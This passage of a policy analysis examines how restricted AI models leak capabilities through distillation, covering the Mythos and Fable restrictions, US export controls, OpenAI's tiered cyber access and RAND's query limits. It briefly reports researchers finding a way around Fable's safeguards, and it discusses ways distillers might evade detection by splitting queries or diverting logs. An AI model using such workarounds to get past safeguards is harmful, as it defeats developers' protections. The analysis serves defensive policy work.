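The statement is still weak evidence that restriction works. Anthropic can report only the attempts it recognises, and someone using a member's stolen access key sparingly might look like the member. The same report describes criminals who stole companies' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. That case didn't involve Mythos, but it shows that a stolen key can remain useful for weeks.

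The report also covers activity only up to August, less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and Glasswing members had Mythos 5 for little more than two of those months. For most of the summer, laboratories had little reason to break into a restricted service, because Fable offered most of the same model through an ordinary account. Anthropic attributes only one attempt on Fable to any of them, so they may have found Opus good enough and easier to distill.

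A restricted model can still produce a lot of text. If Glasswing members spent a tenth of the $100 million in credits on output, at $125 per million tokens, they received 80 billion tokens. That is almost 19 times the size of the data set DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Some members, such as Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models. A short membership list makes it easier to find out who misused a model's answers, but it doesn't make those answers less useful for training.

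### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

The US government imposed the year's tightest restriction, which lasted 19 days. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't verify customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

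The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method exposed no abilities specific to Mythos. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the one working exploit in the report. The administration took a much more serious view, and Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's account is more specific, since it names the models it tested, but the company also had an interest in defending its product.

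On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for some American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable came back the next day, after legitimate customers had been without it for almost three weeks. It had a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic was still negotiating the return of Mythos 5 to other Glasswing members, including those abroad.

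The order also created work for businesses that had done nothing wrong. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they needed internal controls to check the nationality of people using AI tools, which few would have had ready that Friday evening.

Uren thinks the controls probably would have prevented Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. The controls didn't apply to Opus, the distillers' main target, so during the 19-day shutdown distillers lost only what they could have learned from Fable but not from Opus.

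### OpenAI's approved customers

OpenAI at first limited what its model would do for each customer more than it limited who could use it. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary customers get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Vetted defenders get the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware and checking repairs. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, went to a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, under stronger identity checks and monitoring.

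OpenAI illustrates the levels with a published software flaw. The standard model won't write a program that exploits the flaw. The version for vetted defenders writes the program but won't run it against a live target, while GPT-5.5-Cyber will do both.

This arrangement protects against misuse better than against leakage. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was not intended to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5 and was mainly trained to be more permissive. Anyone with an ordinary account could therefore collect examples from GPT-5.5 of the reasoning and programming that hacking depends on. They would not get records of actual attacks, which matter for training an agent, but harmless answers could still pass on part of the hacking ability, as in the chemistry experiments.

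According to Neowin, Anthropic limited Mythos to a few selected companies, while OpenAI opened GPT-5.4-Cyber, an earlier model, to thousands of developers.

OpenAI became more cautious with later models. In late June, at the US government's request, it gave GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). In September it planned to release its Astra model broadly but reserve the most powerful cyber functions for a limited group of testers, according to Fried (2026) in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. In November it introduced a cybersecurity model, which it called "a major leap in security research" in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. At first only a small number of approved customers could use it, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI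 model*.

For leakage, the important difference between these cases is what remained available to everyone else:

| Restricted model | Announced in 2026 | Who could use it at first | What the public could query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | About 50 organisations | Weaker Opus models |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | GPT-5.5, about as capable but less permissive |
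| Mythos 5 | 9 June | Glasswing members | Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards |
| GPT-5.6 | Late June | A small set of approved customers | OpenAI's earlier models |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | A small number of approved customers | OpenAI's general models, with limits on cyber use |

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 are the only clear cases here of a provider holding back a stronger general model, and both restrictions lasted weeks.

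### Proofs from an unreleased model

A provider can publish a model's writing without letting anyone query the model. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large batch of mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not made available. Outsiders could download the finished proofs and train on them, but they couldn't choose the problems, ask for a second attempt or see the model's reasoning.

The volume is small for distillation. Even a thousand manuscripts of 20,000 tokens each would total 20 million tokens, less than 0.5% of the data set for R1's students. Nie and colleagues got a large effect from only 2,000 written solutions, but these were solutions to school problems that the student model could almost solve already. Research problems are much harder for most student models.

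A finished proof also leaves out most of the work, including which approaches failed and why the model chose the one that worked. This may matter less than it would for a bare numerical answer, because a proof, like the computer programs in Jiang's tests, contains much of its own reasoning. A student could learn techniques from it, and perhaps how to check similar arguments, without learning how to find a new proof.

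Rivals could get more from the manuscripts by turning them into reinforcement learning problems. A rival could give its own model a theorem without the proof, let the model make many attempts, and use the published proof to help grade them. The rival could also break a long proof into its intermediate results and set each as an easier problem. This helps only if the model is strong enough to succeed on some attempts.

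Competitors also learn from the proofs that an AI model can solve such problems. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, others realise they can too and put more effort into it. Keeping the model private doesn't prevent this, and neither would publishing fewer proofs, since one famous proof would be enough.

Some of Mythos Preview's work also reached the public. Anthropic published technical details of a number of flaws after they were fixed, including ways the model had found to exploit them. Open-source developers also normally publish their fixes. Glasswing's discoveries will add to the public lists of flaws that Zhipu used to build its hacking exercises. Defenders need this information to protect their systems, so Anthropic can't keep all of it secret without defeating the project's purpose.

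### How long rivals take without the teacher

If query access were essential, rivals should need much longer to match abilities that no provider has served to the public, but the few known cases don't show a very long delay. The academics who nearly matched AlphaFold 2 in seven months had no public service to query while they worked, and the laboratories that soon followed OpenAI's o1 couldn't see its full reasoning. We don't know how much sooner either group would have finished with full access.

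The best available forecast for Mythos Preview comes from its developer, Anthropic, which in June expected many other companies to have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, or roughly 8 to 14 months after it announced the model. OpenAI may have needed less time, since by 1 September, under five months after the announcement, it considered Astra's strongest cyber functions too sensitive for general use. A decision to restrict a model is weaker evidence of its capability than a test score, but it suggests that a well-funded American rival didn't need to query Mythos to make rapid progress.

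Chinese laboratories are a better test of whether restricting access to abilities slows their spread, since they have less computing power and more reason to distill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did poorly on cyber tests, which is consistent with such a slowdown, but it was similarly weak in hard mathematics, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of access.

Epoch AI expects withholding models to weaken distillation. Companies with the most computing power could keep their best models for themselves or selected customers, making it harder for poorer rivals to keep up. They could also use those models to speed up their own research, so they wouldn't lose all the benefit of a model by withholding it from the public. Their lead may grow while rivals train on the outputs of older models.

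The blog Interconnected (not the Interconnects newsletter) argues that gated release would be only a "temporary setback" for some Chinese laboratories. Its author, who had recently visited most of the leading ones, thinks they distill mainly because they lack good training data. China has no equivalent of American data suppliers such as Scale and Mercor, and one Chinese team that tried local suppliers found their work poor. But setting up a data business is much easier than making advanced chips, so the author expects comparable suppliers to appear if laboratories can no longer take data from American models.

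The author also expected independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot to suffer most, because Alibaba, Xiaomi and other large technology companies could use data from their own businesses. That now looks doubtful, because Anthropic later attributed its largest distillation campaign to Alibaba and a smaller one to Xiaomi. This suggests that shopping records and phone usage data can't replace a strong model's solutions to programming problems, or at least that these companies didn't treat them as a replacement.

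The rest of the argument is more convincing, but even a temporary setback could be worth causing. If building a good supply of expert data took a year, the delay would affect two generations of models at laboratories that normally replace their models every six months. Epoch AI's point and the blog's are compatible, because withholding a model can preserve a lead for a while without making it permanent.

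How long withholding a model delays distillers depends partly on the next-best model they can use as a teacher. While Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, distillers could use Opus, and after nine weeks they could try Fable. For a longer delay, a provider has to hold back successive models, and other providers have to do the same.

### What restriction costs

Legitimate users lose most directly. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even after expanding in June, Glasswing had only about 200 members. Flaws that Mythos Preview could have found in non-members' software remained unless a member happened to use the same code.

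Biologists faced a similar problem because Fable initially passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to give a small number of approved researchers fuller access. In its September report, the company explained that such limits may be hard to remove because the same research can lead to a medicine or a toxin, and a classifier can't reliably tell which one the user intends. It concluded that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. Honest researchers without an institution to vouch for them could therefore be denied access to those abilities.

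The lost revenue is harder to estimate. Mythos Preview's list price was two and a half times Fable's, but Glasswing members at first paid with credits from Anthropic, and the company hasn't published what a general release would have earned. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that the company has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. His position makes him well informed but also gives him an interest in the claim.

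On 30 November Amodei announced a broader restriction. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's shares jumped on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently didn't expect the pause to be ruinous, although one day's trading is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost. The pause applies only to new models, so Anthropic can still earn money from the models it has already released, and distillers can still query them. It is too early to tell whether rivals will fall further behind.

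Restriction also makes it harder for outsiders to check what a developer says about its model. Anthropic published a 244-page model card, a document describing the model and its tests, for Mythos Preview. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published a model card without also offering the model commercially. Readers could learn a great deal from the card, but only people with access to the model could repeat the tests.

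Selected testers can make up for some of this. Before Fable's release, outside participants in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around its safeguards without finding one, although Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. When Fable returned in July, Anthropic opened another programme in which security researchers could submit weaknesses. A developer can invite testers to try a model it never releases, but the later programme depends on many people being able to use the model, including some the developer wouldn't have thought to invite.

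## What leakage means for programs that guard weights and serve the model

A program that lets anyone query its model, even if only its own staff, can't contain the model's abilities by guarding the weights alone. Guarding them is still worthwhile, because someone who steals the weights gains much more than someone who trains another model on the outputs. How much more depends on who can query the model, how much output they can take away, and whether the program aims to stay ahead of rivals or to contain one dangerous skill.

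### What guarding the weights protects

Guarding the weights mainly protects the original model. Toner points out that a thief who takes the weights gets the model's capabilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. A distiller has to supply some of each and usually ends up with a weaker model, which may also lack abilities the distiller never thought to ask about.

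Guarding the weights also keeps the original model's safeguards in place. Someone trying to misuse a served model has to get past its refusals and filters every time, while someone with the weights can remove them permanently. This protection doesn't extend to distilled copies. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, point out that several companies base release decisions on how much risk a model adds beyond what is already available. A poorly safeguarded copy can therefore make it easier for other developers to justify riskier releases.

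Guarding the weights also gives training methods some protection, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned a year's worth of new methods could match the same performance with about a third of the computing power. But they also list 44 ways to obtain such knowledge, many of which involve people talking to each other. A program that compartmentalizes its weights but not its staff and documents blocks only one of them.

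Distillers can't copy abilities that the program hasn't yet served, but they can switch to a new model within a day of its release, as Anthropic reported MiniMax did.

Guarding the weights also gains the program lead time. Suppose the program finishes a model in January, when a thief could take the weights, and opens it to customers in April. A distiller can't start until April, and if it needs three months to collect answers, filter them and train, its copy is ready in July. The program has kept the ability exclusive for six months, but half of that time comes from serving the model late. If a rival would have built an equally good model on its own by May, the program has gained only four months.

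### What it leaves exposed

Guarding the weights doesn't protect anything that users can get the model to write. Toner treats distillation mainly as a threat to training data, because a rival can use a model's answers to re-create the kind of data set the model's developer paid for. Data can also leak without anyone querying the model. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from the data supplier Mercor, and Toner thinks much of it could help train advanced models.

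Dividing the weights among performers may also protect less than it appears. RAND notes that many models are mixtures of experts, in which different parts of the network handle different inputs, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. A performer who legitimately holds a quarter of such a model could start from those weights and try to train replacements for the rest on the assembled model's answers. This would probably be easier than distilling the model from scratch, though that would depend on which quarter the performer held.

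### RAND's limits on queries

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights leaves the misuse of legitimate APIs out of its scope, but it includes distillation among 38 ways to steal a model. To protect against criminal groups and insiders, it recommends that a company block queries that look like distillation and suspend accounts in severe cases. It also recommends checking queries across all of a user's sessions and across all users at any given time, so that nobody can avoid detection by dividing the work, and making sure that no separate API bypasses these checks.

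RAND also recommends limits on output, but they are designed to prevent theft of the weights and are much too loose to prevent distillation. One option lets researchers run any code on the weights as long as the total output each year stays below 1% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes, or 2.5 billion tokens of text at about four bytes per token. This is more than half of what DeepSeek used to train R1's students. RAND also suggests giving up to 50 accounts a quota of one gigabyte a month each, which would let them extract a combined 12.5 billion tokens a month.

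Limits on speed have the same weakness. RAND calculates that even at 100 tokens per second, a thief would probably need months to extract the full weights through one set of credentials. At that speed, a distiller could collect 4 billion tokens in 15 months with one account, or in less than five days with 100 accounts.

Some experts RAND consulted considered output limits extremely useful and compatible with normal use, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. RAND was clearer that serving a model conflicts with protecting it from the most capable states. Its highest security level keeps weights on a completely isolated network except for production use, and it said companies would need more research before they could serve models at that level.

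RAND wrote these measures for individual AI companies, so applying them to a national program with several performers, or to a service for government staff, requires some inference.

### Four ways to serve a model

| Who can query the model | Example | Likely source of output for a distiller | What guarding the weights preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Claude Opus | Fake accounts and resellers | The original model and its safeguards |
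| Vetted organisations | Mythos 5 | A member's staff or stolen credentials | Also some lead time |
| Government users | GenAI.mil | Recruited users or stored conversations | Also lead time, if the public has no similar model |
| Only the builders | A model still in testing | Recruited staff or a break-in | Most of the model's capability |

A public API gives distillers the most opportunity. Even if identity checks make fake accounts more expensive, the provider knows little about what most customers intend to do with the answers.

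The provider knows what each vetted organisation, such as a member of Project Glasswing, is supposed to be doing. A hospital that joined such a program to check its software would have no obvious reason to request a million solutions to mathematics problems. A large software company might have such a reason, so vetting works less well for the members most able to train their own model.

The Pentagon's GenAI.mil shows how large a service for government users can become. It opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian staff and contractors. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it, and about half a million seemed to use it almost every day. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published the following day, gives a higher figure from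 another official. By either count, a foreign intelligence service would have well over a million possible recruits.

GenAI.mil offers versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, which a distiller could query through ordinary accounts, so it doesn't test whether guarding the weights while serving the model contains the model's abilities. Containment would matter if the government offered its staff a stronger model than the public could use. The Pentagon also plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks, whose users need security clearances and can't simply send output over the internet.

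Text is much easier to smuggle out than weights. Four billion tokens take up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap USB stick, whereas a leading model's weights take up several terabytes. An alarm set to detect transfers large enough to contain the weights could miss the text. One expert told RAND that isolated classified networks had about 300 unintended communications a year. Serving a model on isolated networks also makes the weights harder to guard, because each network needs its own copy.

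If only the builders can query the model, a distiller has to recruit one of them or break into their systems. The program can also control the computers and buildings the builders use. But it gives up the benefits of outside use, and its staff can still produce a lot of text with the model.

### How long it takes to divert 4 billion tokens

The size of a service affects how quickly outsiders could collect a useful amount of its output. If N users each draw q tokens a day, and someone diverts a share f of the total, the time needed to collect B tokens is

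days = B / (N × q × f)

Suppose each user receives 50,000 output tokens a day and someone diverts 1% of those tokens. The table shows how long it would take to collect 4 billion tokens, roughly the amount DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. The middle row replaces the assumed usage with an estimate for GenAI.mil.

| Service | Output per day | Diverted per day | Time to collect 4 billion tokens |
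|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 users | 150 million | 1.5 million | About 7 years |
| GenAI.mil, early use | 350 million | 3.5 million | About 3 years |
| 3 million users | 150 billion | 1.5 billion | Under 3 days |

The GenAI.mil estimate comes from CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026), which reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts by late May. That is about 44 prompts per user in five and a half months. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, the whole service produced about as much text as 7,000 people would receive at 50,000 tokens a day each. The assumed rate is therefore far too high for GenAI.mil's typical early user but reasonable for programmers and people who use AI agents. Pentagon staff had created 100,000 agents by April, so the average has probably risen.

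If each spy passes on everything the model writes for them, diverting the assumed 1% would take 30 spies in the small hypothetical service and 30,000 in the large one. But the number of spies doesn't grow just because the workforce does, and 30 spies would need about seven years to collect enough output in either service. To finish in a year, a distiller would need about 220 accounts. That many would be hard to hide in the small service, where they would be 7% of users, but they would be less than 0.01% of users in the large one.

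A 1% leak is more plausible if it comes from the service's own systems, such as a server that relays some traffic or a contractor that stores conversations. Logs are an especially attractive target, and providers need them to detect distillation. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If the service with 3 million users kept its logs for 30 days, they would contain 4.5 trillion tokens of output, more than 1,000 times as much as DeepSeek's data set. A program that serves many people should guard its logs about as carefully as its weights.

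Four billion tokens is only a benchmark from one experiment. DeepSeek chose its prompts, checked many of the answers and trained students that were much weaker than the leading models. Someone who steals ordinary office conversations gets whatever the users asked, so 4 billion tokens of summaries and emails would teach a student much less mathematics. A laboratory that already has a strong model might need far more text to improve it noticeably, but a few thousand good examples might be enough to teach one narrow skill. The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing services than for predicting when a copy will appear. On these assumptions, the larger service leaks 1,000 times as fast, however much text the distiller needs.

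### When one performer can query another's component

One performer in a program might build a model that solves problems while another builds a model that checks the solutions. The first performer doesn't have the checker's weights, but it has to query the checker every day to see whether the two models work together. It could save the checker's verdicts and explanations and train a substitute on them. None of the distillation experiments involved performers in a shared program, but the same methods would apply.

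The performer would have some advantages over a foreign distiller. It has a legitimate account, so it doesn't need resellers or false identities. Its own model produces the same kind of input the checker normally receives, so the performer doesn't have to guess which prompts to send. It also needs to imitate only one task, which usually works better than copying everything a model can do.

The fine-tuning wouldn't take much computing power. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so one pass through DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens with a 32-billion-weight student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Eight Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed could finish in about three days. A much larger student or a stage of reinforcement learning would take far more computing power, but a performer that trains AI models for a living would probably have the equipment.

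The performer would also need a capable base model and could start with a strong open-weight model. Such a model would help less if the missing component did something unusual, such as interpreting data from a classified sensor, because no public model would have learned much about that task.

Queries would be the easiest requirement for the program to control. Fifty engineers each collecting 50,000 tokens a day would need more than four years to reach 4 billion. But an automated test that sends 20,000 prompts a night and gets 1,000 tokens back from each would collect as many in 200 days, and it would look like ordinary engineering work.

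If the performer can query only the assembled model, it can try to imitate the whole system instead. A successful imitation would be a greater loss for the program, but it would also be harder to achieve, especially if part of the system's ability comes from the harness that runs its components.

A program can respond with several controls, each of which has a gap:

- **Query quotas.** The program should set these for each performer as a whole, so that opening more accounts doesn't help. At 10 million tokens a month, 4 billion would take 33 years. But 2,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each would still fit into a single month, so a quota does little to protect a narrow skill.
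- **Logging.** The program office can keep the logs itself and compare each performer's queries with its test plan. It can't tell from the logs whether a performer later trained a model on answers it had good reason to request.
- **Narrow interfaces.** The checker could return only "correct" or "incorrect". This would give away much less, but it would also make faults harder to diagnose, and verdicts alone can still provide rewards for reinforcement learning.
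- **Contract terms.** Performers can agree not to train on each other's outputs, to keep records of their training runs and to let inspectors examine their models. These terms should work better than a public provider's terms of service, because the program knows who the performers are and can withhold payment.

An interface that protects weights well can still do little to prevent distillation. RAND suggests giving trusted researchers one interface that returns the outputs of the model's final layer and another that returns gradients, which show how changing the input would change the result. RAND considers these hard to abuse for extracting the full weights. But they reveal far more per query than text does, and a student model could learn from them efficiently. Performers who need only finished answers should get only text.

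Inspection could make contract terms much more effective. A provider that suspects a foreign laboratory usually has to test the released model from outside, but a program office could examine a performer's weights and training data directly, and look for watermarks with the original text at hand.

Anthropic has also used technical limits to reinforce its terms, which forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. The technical documentation for Fable 5, which Willison quotes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, describes safeguards that make Claude less useful for building frontier models. Anthropic reasoned that terms alone would favour the people most willing to break them. A split program would have trouble copying this approach because its performers are paid to build parts of a frontier model.

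### Whether a late copy matters

One could still argue that leakage hardly matters in a fast race, because a distilled copy is out of date when it arrives. Suppose the leader's capability, on some measure, doubles every year. A rival six months behind then has about 71% of that capability. If AI systems speed up AI research and the doubling time falls to three months, a rival still six months behind has only 25%.

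The same calculation shows why a rival would want to distill. If capability doubles every three months, a rival that cut its delay from nine months to six would go from 12.5% of the leader's capability to 25%. Wildeford and Bearman argue that a country that closes the gap this way would enter the cycle of AI-driven research from a stronger starting position. They also point out that better programming agents help build the next model. Their argument assumes that the copied ability transfers well, which they admit is unclear and disputed.

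How much leakage matters depends largely on whether the program's goal is to stay ahead of competitors. If so, it may be able to tolerate copies that are always a generation old. If the goal is to keep people from using AI to break into hospital computer systems, an old copy is still dangerous, even if the leader's newest model is much better. In that case, the delay before a copy appears helps only if defenders use it to fix the vulnerable systems.

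### Whether rivals have the computing power to benefit

A rival with few chips can't make full use of the answers it collects, because it needs computing power for reinforcement learning and more to run the finished model for many users. The United States has about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, according to a Federal Reserve analysis cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Even with an equally good model, Chinese companies could run far fewer copies than American companies could.

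This objection is strong where scale matters, as in automating research or serving a whole economy. But Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation gives a several-fold saving, which could offset much of the disadvantage in training. Just Security describes distillation as one of several ways Chinese companies have adapted to chip controls, along with smuggling chips and using data centres in other countries.

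A group that wants one narrow skill needs much less computing power, since it can fine-tune a small student model in days and run a few copies. The objection doesn't apply to performers in a split program, because the program may supply their computing power.

### When wide service is the purpose

For some programs, broad access is the reason to build or buy the model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) presents the service as a way to give the people who defend the country access to the company's tools. An official quoted by Harper said that only about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI before GenAI.mil. Such a program would defeat its purpose if it excluded most of its users to prevent leakage. Toner also warns that focusing too much on distillation could distract from other threats, such as hackers and disloyal staff.

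A program can serve many people without giving all of them its strongest model. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wants to match the size of the model to the task, mainly because the department and the industry are short of computing capacity. Someone who summarises memos doesn't need a model that can find unknown flaws in an operating system. Giving that person a smaller model would save money and reduce the number of accounts through which the strongest abilities could leak.

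The program would still have to assume that outsiders could copy much of what the smaller model can do. It would also have to test whether that model's harmless answers help a student model acquire the restricted skill, as a frontier model's answers did in the chemistry experiments. If they do, the program has to either restrict the smaller model too or accept the leak.
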